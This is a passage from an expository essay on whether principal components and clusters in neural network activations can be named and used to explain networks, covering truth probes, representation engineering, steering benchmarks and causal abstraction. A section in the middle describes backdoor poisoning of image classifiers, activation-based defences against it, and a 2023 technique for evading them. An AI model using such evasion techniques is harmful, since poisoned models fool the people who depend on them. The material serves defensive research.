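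"Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to appear in a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural prompt. It described Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

A small example shows how this can happen without any change in the model's information about the review. Suppose that the review moves the difference vector by 2 in one direction and Alice's opinion moves it by 3 in another:

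| Review | Alice's opinion | Difference with Alice | Difference without Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (2, 3) | (2, 0) |
| positive | negative | (2, −3) | (2, 0) |
| negative | positive | (−2, 3) | (−2, 0) |
| negative | negative | (−2, −3) | (−2, 0) |

Without Alice, the first component follows the review and classifies every case correctly. With her, the variances are 4 and 9, so the first component follows her opinion and classifies two of the four reviews correctly. An analyst who had named the component "truth" based on the last column would have no warning that it had changed. The experiments are consistent with this, because a classifier trained on the correct answers still worked well on the modified prompts.

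Even the name "Alice's opinion" may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only track whether the prompt contains the same word twice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive". Their results can't distinguish between these two interpretations.

Some experiments turned out differently. When the task was to identify a text's topic, Chinchilla's first component still followed the right answer, and "Banana" and "Shed" appeared on the second. A model with additional training to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times to get a clear effect. In another test, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs followed her answers, but PCA and k-means remained accurate.

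So these methods can find the right answer, but only if it is the most prominent difference left in the data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the third step of the procedure. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent may not be knowledge either. An analyst who knew about the extra words could subtract separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. This would remove that distraction too, but not any the analyst hadn't noticed.

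### Choosing the name before the component

Researchers can also choose the concept first and build the prompts around it. *Representation Engineering* (2023) popularised this approach, which aims to monitor and control a model through its internal representations of concepts. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the basic method, linear artificial tomography (LAT). The researcher fills in a template that asks the model to consider how much of a concept, such as honesty, is in a piece of text. The template ends just before the model would state the amount. The researcher records the last activation vector for many texts, takes differences between the vectors, applies PCA to the differences, and names the first component "honesty".

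Here the name comes from the prompts, not from looking at the result. The analyst therefore has much less freedom to choose a name, but the component can still reflect anything else that differs between the texts. If the honest texts are also more polite, the first component may reflect politeness.

How much the differences help depends on how the researcher pairs the texts. If each pair contains the same text with only the honesty changed, the subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share. If the pairs are random, it cancels very little. For two vectors *h* and *h*′ drawn independently from a set with covariance matrix *C*,

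covariance of (*h* − *h*′) = *C* + *C* = 2*C*

Doubling every entry does not change the components or their shares of the variance. Random pairs therefore give the same result as ordinary PCA, unless the researcher rescales the differences.

Using matched pairs can also cause PCA to miss the concept. If the researcher always subtracts the dishonest version from the honest one, honesty adds roughly the same vector to every difference, and centring the data removes that vector. The researcher can avoid this by varying the order of subtraction, or by using the average difference instead of PCA.

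### How well do named components work?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. The examples for each concept were 72 texts that contained it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. Each method used these examples to produce one direction for the concept, except the sparse autoencoders, which already had a feature with a matching description.

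The detection score in the table is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, another model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Wu and colleagues combined these ratings so that a low rating on any of them pulled down the combined score.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
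|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA came last of these six at detection and close to last at steering. Wu and colleagues computed the first component only from texts that contained the concept, so it shows how those texts differ from one another rather than from other texts. But they report that using all the texts made no significant difference. LAT did better than the sparse autoencoders at detection and worse at steering.

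The linear classifier detected the concepts almost as well as any method, but steered the model no better than PCA did. A direction can therefore indicate a concept very well without being a good way to produce it, and calling it "the direction for" the concept hides this difference.

Bad names may also explain some of the poor scores. An automatic system wrote the descriptions of the sparse autoencoders' features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead named features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tags that users had given to the posts on which it was active. With these names, some sets of features steered about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model.

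This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site, whereas AxBench had fixed its 500 concepts in advance. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their original names, so the improvement came partly from the selection and not only from better names.

### When PCA does better than sparse autoencoders

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests more specifically whether part of an activation vector represents a particular step of a calculation. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a 1, whereas 30 + 47 needs no carrying. If the model works the same way and part of the vector represents the carried digit, replacing only that part in the first sum with the same part from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted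 answer.

The table gives scores averaged over layers. The first four columns of figures are for four-choice school science questions, where the swap involved either the answer itself or its position in the list.

| What the swap uses | Gemma, answer | Gemma, position | Llama, answer | Llama, position | Llama, carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 | 54 |
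| Single units | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 | 47 |
| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 | 37 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 | 38 |

Principal components clearly beat the sparse autoencoders on the science questions and did about as well on the carried digit. But they did not consistently beat single units, so the result is better evidence that these autoencoder features are weak than that PCA is strong.

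PCA probably did better here than on AxBench because Mueller and colleagues let it use more than one component. They used a training procedure to choose which components to swap, based on examples of the outputs that the hypothesis predicted, so nobody had to guess what a component meant. The score therefore measures whether some combination of components carries the answer's position, and doesn't support a name for any one of them.

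Newer methods have improved on these results. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that a method based on the local shape of activation space beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points on another multiple-choice task, and also beat PCA on that task in Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results in a competition based on the same benchmark.

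### Finding poisoned data without naming anything

Some uses of PCA and clustering don't depend on a name. An attacker can poison a training set by adding mislabeled images with a small mark in the corner, such as marked pictures of dogs labeled "cat". The trained network works normally on unmarked images but classifies marked ones as cats.

In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry proposed looking for the poisoned images in the network's activations. The defender takes all the training images labelled "cat", centres their activation vectors and finds the top singular direction, which is the first principal component. The defender then removes the images farthest out along it and retrains the network. In the same year, Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed dividing each class into two clusters and treating an unusually small cluster as suspicious.

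The defender doesn't need to know what the direction represents. If it also picks out some odd but genuine cats, the only cost is a few lost images. What matters is that the poisoned images stand out, and we can calculate when they will. If they make up a share ε of the class and their activations are shifted by a distance *d*, they add

ε(1 − ε)*d*²

to the variance in the direction of the shift. With 5% poisoned images, this is 0.0475*d*². Suppose that the genuine cats have a variance of 1 in that direction and 4 in the direction in which they vary most. The poison determines the first component only if *d* is greater than about 8. Below that, the defender would be removing unusual cats.

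In 2021, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues partly repaired this weakness by estimating how the genuine images vary and rescaling the activations accordingly, so that a smaller shift could stand out. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can add some marked images with their correct labels, which makes the network less likely to separate the poisoned images from the genuine ones. A defence that relies on this separation can then miss the poisoned images, so finding no suspicious cluster doesn't show that the data are clean.

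### What supports a name

A component's name is a claim about inputs the analyst hasn't looked at yet, so it should at least fit new data. Checking this guards against directions that fit a few points by chance, as Bullinaria's did for his random groups of words. But many rival names could fit new data from the same source too. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, well above PCA and the sparse autoencoders. A direction could therefore score very well on new texts by tracking vocabulary rather than the concept.

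Wu and colleagues tried to make this harder by including texts that used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of rivers, such a text could be about a bank that lends money. Data from another source also help. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that a unit's apparent meaning could change with the dataset used to identify it.

A component named "truth" may instead track what most people believe, which is the most troublesome alternative. If the two agree on 95% of questions, a component that follows popular belief will get 95% right. It will score about the same on a thousand more questions of the same kind, and only the 50 or so where truth and popular belief differ can reveal the mistake. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models, contains many such cases.

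Farquhar and colleagues tried the unsupervised methods on it with Chinchilla. Accuracy was poor with an ordinary prompt. It improved, especially for PCA and k-means, when the prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. They argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. This argument isn't decisive, because Burns and colleagues say their method requires the model to evaluate the answers, and the instructions may have changed whether it did.

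There may also be too many rival features to test one by one. Burns has suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups would help a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

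Barez and colleagues report a growing demand for claims about models' internals to be falsifiable and reproducible. CCS results were not reproducible, because runs on the same data found different features. PCA depends much less on random initialization, but an analyst can still repeat it with other prompts and check whether the first component keeps its meaning. To make a component's name falsifiable, the analyst has to predict where new inputs will fall along the component, and choose inputs for which rival names would imply different positions. If a component represents truth, "Are cats mammals? Yes" should lie at its "true" end even when the prompt adds that Alice says they aren't.

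## What must be added to a description of activations to make it an explanation?

A name for a pattern in a network's activations can fit every new input without explaining the network's output. Even if we are sure that the main fork in NETtalk's cluster tree separates vowels from consonants, the tree doesn't show that NETtalk pronounces text by first separating them. That is a much stronger claim, and philosophers disagree about what would justify it.

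There are three questions here that are easy to run together:

- What does the network do? It turns letters into sounds and rarely confuses a vowel with a consonant. We can find this out by testing it on new words, without looking at the hidden layer.
- How does it do it? The words "by first separating" offer an answer to this.
- Why did training produce a network that works this way? An answer would mention the training words, the coding of the targets and the initial weights.

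Van Gelder warned in 1991 against confusing the last two. Most of the philosophical dispute is about how.

The word "first" in the claim is also misleading. NETtalk has a single hidden layer, so it distinguishes vowels from consonants in the same step as it distinguishes the "c" in "cat" from the "c" in "city". The top fork of the tree marks the largest distance between clusters, not the earliest decision. At most, the claim can mean that the hidden layer separates vowels from consonants and the output layer then uses that separation to choose a sound.

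### Parts and their activities

On the mechanistic account, we explain what a whole does by describing its components, their activities and their organisation. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model can "explain (rather than redescribe)" a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto the mechanism, however accurate its predictions are. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or properties of the system, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations.

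For NETtalk, this means finding out which hidden units encode the distinction between vowels and consonants, which input weights make those units respond, and which output weights pass the distinction on. The cluster tree does not show this, because its leaves represent average activations and its forks represent the distances between them, rather than components of the network.

A mechanist might still accept the tree as a hint towards a "how-possibly" model. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) gives the example of a computer simulation of vision. Its steps might produce some of the right behaviour, but nobody has to believe that the visual system contains them. A "how-actually" model describes the real components and what they do.

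The mechanistic account is too permissive, because a complete list of NETtalk's 18,629 weights satisfies it. Kaplan and Craver also hold that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail, which would make this list the best possible explanation of NETtalk. Mapping variables onto components doesn't tell us which details are relevant, so a mechanist can't exclude the list just by replying that only relevant detail counts.

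Van Gelder objects that a network's units are so numerous and so alike that describing their interactions helps very little, so he prefers to explain the network's behaviour by its overall state.

Ross (2014) argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that at least one mathematical model in neuroscience explains without meeting Kaplan and Craver's condition. She calls it a minimal model explanation, a term from the philosopher Robert Batterman. Such an explanation accounts for why different systems behave alike by showing that their differences in detail do not affect the behavior. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) also defends a kind of computational explanation that is distinct from mechanistic explanation.

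The trees show that the three NETtalk networks share a hierarchy despite their different weights. But to explain why the differences in weights don't matter, we would need a theory like the one Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out for linear networks, which implies that different small initial weights lead to nearly the same arrangement.

### Changing the separation and watching the output

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarise James Woodward's 2003 interventionist account: to explain an outcome is to identify what makes a difference to it, to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and to make some control over the outcome possible, at least in principle. The account doesn't require a list of parts. A direction in activation space qualifies if changing the network's position along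 it would change the output.

The letter "y" would make a good test, because it is a vowel in "gym" and a consonant in "yes". An experimenter could run NETtalk on "gym", replace the part of the hidden vector that separates vowels from consonants with the same part from "yes", and see whether the network now produces the "y" of "yes". If it doesn't, that would be evidence against the claim that NETtalk uses this distinction, even if the cluster tree separates vowels from consonants cleanly. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added noise to all of NETtalk's weights at once, which doesn't test this distinction in particular.

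Lampinen and colleagues take a pragmatic view, citing the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022). A pattern of activity counts as a representation insofar as we can reliably decode the expected information from it and changing it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. For example, reactivating the pattern for a stimulus should produce the usual response without the stimulus. To meet this standard for NETtalk, an analyst would have to tell vowels from consonants using the hidden vectors for single letters in new words, and then make the network produce a vowel by imposing the vowel pattern on a consonant. The published tree doesn't even show that the decoding works, because its leaves are averages over many words.

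On Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), distances between hidden states that mirror similarities between sounds help to explain the network's success only if later processing uses those distances. This condition is hard for cluster trees to meet, because they show only distances. In Bullinaria's reading network, "pint" lay next to "tint" but had a different vowel, so the output layer was not treating neighbours alike. The gap between vowels and consonants in NETtalk may meet the condition, but we would have to examine the network's output weights to know.

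A tree alone is therefore not an explanation on any of the four accounts, but the same experiment would not satisfy all their proponents. A successful swap between "gym" and "yes" would be enough for an interventionist, while a mechanist would still want to know which units and weights were responsible.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the explanation is complete. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to change. The experiment can confirm that a component matters, but it can't reveal the ones that these methods missed.

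A strong intervention can also hide other causes. Suppose that two separate signals in the hidden layer mark a vowel, each with a value of 3, and that an S-shaped output unit adds them:

| Change to one of the signals | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.998 |
| Set to −3, its normal value for a consonant | −3 + 3 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Set to −20 | −20 + 3 = −17 | almost 0 |

Setting this signal to its normal consonant value leaves the output undecided, because the other signal still indicates a vowel. An experimenter who tried only −20 would wrongly conclude that this signal alone determines the output.

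### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues offer a precise version of the interventionist idea. The analyst first writes down a hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables. The network implements the algorithm if there is a way of translating its states into values of those variables such that interventions on the two always agree. In symbols,

τ(network after intervention *i*) = algorithm after intervention ω(*i*)

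where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The order must not matter. Changing the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm sets a variable *B*₁ to 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they don't, sets a variable *B*₂ in the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

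Now take a network in which two hidden units compare the second pair of inputs, *x*₃ and *x*₄:

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

The units *h*₃ and *h*₄ are both 0 if the second pair of inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so *B*₂ corresponds to whether *h*₃ equals *h*₄. Another two units do the same for the first pair, and later units compare the results. The test is to run two complete inputs, then run the first again with *B*₂ set to its value from the second. In the network, this means copying the values of *h*₃ and *h*₄ from the second input's run.

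| Run | First pair | Second pair | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | *h*₃ and *h*₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Second input | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| First input after the swap | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | yes |

The algorithm and the network both change their answer to "yes", although the answer to each original input was "no", so the swap can't have worked just by copying the second input's answer.

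Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task, they could not find separate groups of units for *B*₁ and *B*₂ until they rotated the axes of the hidden layer. PCA also rotates the axes, but it selects them by variance, while a search for a causal abstraction selects them by whether swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. In the two-unit network whose output depends on Y alone, PCA puts the axis for X first, while such a search would select the axis for Y.

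The claim about NETtalk is incomplete as an algorithm. It predicts what should happen to the "y" in "gym", but not what sound the "a" in "cat" should become if the network treats it as a consonant. The analyst has to add variables and rules that the tree doesn't provide before most swaps have a predicted result.

Mistakes raise a subtler problem. Suppose NETtalk classifies some "y" as a consonant when it should be a vowel. An algorithm that makes the same mistake would fit the network better than one that always classifies "y" correctly. But we can say that the network misrepresents the letter only by comparing the network with the correct algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues recognise, to speak of misrepresentation we therefore seem to have to prefer some algorithms that fit less well, perhaps because they are simpler.

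### When any algorithm fits any network

How much freedom should the analyst have in translating the network's states? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unlimited freedom the test becomes trivial. Any algorithm for a task fits any network, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
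2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

This is roughly because each hidden state belongs to only one input, so a complicated enough translation can in effect look up the input and work out the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can choose a hidden state that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. By this standard, a network that met the conditions would count as pronouncing text by first separating vowels from consonants, and equally by first separating the letters A to M from the letters N to Z.

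Sutter and colleagues also showed that a program can learn such translations in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task in which a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a nonlinear translation, the swaps gave the predicted result almost every time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

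Sutter and colleagues had less success with an algorithm that just copies the first object before computing the answer, which they tested in a small network trained on the two pairs of objects. Even with a nonlinear translation, the swaps succeeded only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. They think their translation network was too small. So a translation may be difficult to find, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

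### Can we rule out the trivial translations?

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, swaps with a linear translation became nearly perfect only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as we would expect of a sensible measure. But Sutter and colleagues admit they can't give a formal reason for trusting this measure.

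An analyst who insisted on linear translations could also overlook a variable that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them nonlinearly. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol, and the order of magnitude of its length encoded the symbol's position in the sequence.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the theorem's consequence. They count even a contrived translation as a genuine implementation, because it gives the experimenter complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

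One of their examples shows how liberal this definition is. A circuit for the two pairs of objects computes *D*₁, whether the first pair match, and separately computes the final answer, *D*₂, directly from all four inputs. It outputs *D*₂, so changing *D*₁ alone has no effect on the output. Yet we can recover whether the second pair match by checking whether *D*₁ equals *D*₂, and with suitable rewiring we can imitate any intervention on *B*₁ or *B*₂. The circuit therefore implements the step-by-step algorithm on their definition. Most people would say that the circuit doesn't work that way, and it seems better to agree with them than to use "implement" so broadly.

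Geiger and colleagues add something more persuasive, the ability to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't tested. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A translation that fits only the original cases gives us no reason to expect this. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear translations to locate variables in language models and could then better predict how the models would do on altered tasks. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might have to do so with prices in Turkish lira.

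Sutter and colleagues have evidence that a translation can fail this requirement. Their nonlinear translations worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from the data used to fit the translations.

For NETtalk, an analyst should determine the vowel–consonant direction from one set of words, then make the swaps along that same direction in words with different spelling patterns. If the direction still worked in those words, that would be good evidence for the claim, whether or not it was among the leading principal components.

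### Is a good compression already an explanation?

On a more generous view of PCA and cluster analysis, a good compression is itself a form of understanding. Nobody understands NETtalk by reading its weights. Its cluster tree replaces 79 averages of 80 numbers each (6,320 numbers) with 78 forks and a few labels. After studying the tree, we can say something general about the network that we couldn't say before.

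Geiger and colleagues give perhaps the best argument for this view. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that favour short descriptions. If so, a short description of a task may well resemble the solution a network has learned, so looking for one is a sensible way to find out how the network works.

But this argument concerns short descriptions of the task or its solution, while PCA and cluster analysis compress the activations. For the two-unit network whose output depends on Y alone, the sentence "the output follows Y" is even shorter than a description by the first component. Unlike the component, it also predicts every output, including those after an intervention. We need to compress the answers to questions about what the network would do.

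Compression is also useful for explanation. A complete table of a network's responses to every possible intervention would contain the answers to all of an interventionist's questions, but it would be even harder to understand than the list of weights. A component that later layers actually use lets us state many of those answers briefly.

### Why training produced the separation

If the "y" test succeeded and we also knew which weights carried the distinction, we would know how NETtalk separates vowels from consonants and uses the result. We still wouldn't know why three networks with different initial weights all learned to do so.

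The networks may separate vowels from consonants because the target code treats them differently. To test this, an experimenter could train new networks with a separate output unit for each speech sound, so that no unit stands for vowel height or stress. If vowels and consonants still formed the main branches, the original coding was not necessary for the separation. We would learn little from this experiment about how the original networks use the separation, and little from swapping hidden states in a finished network about why training produced it.

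Lampinen and colleagues discuss two reasons why separately trained systems might resemble one another. The systems may face the same constraints, such as which solutions are efficient to compute or easy to learn. Or they may merely share the easiest features, which account for most of the variance in all of them. The difference between vowels and consonants may dominate all three trees because it is among the easiest things for NETtalk to learn, even if the finer distinctions matter just as much for pronunciation.

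Geiger and colleagues note that knowing how a network learns also matters for prediction, because an algorithm that fits the network now may not predict its behavior after further training.

Shea gives training a larger role, since on his theory the circumstances in which a network developed partly determine the content of its states. One objection imagines a network whose weights were set at random and happen to match those of the trained NETtalk exactly. Every intervention would have the same effect in both networks, so mechanists and interventionists would explain their outputs in the same way. Shea accepts that development makes a difference to content, and argues that without a developmental history there is less reason to assign content at all. Even if he is right about content, both networks would pronounce "gym" in the same way, and only the explanation of how they came to do so would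 differ.
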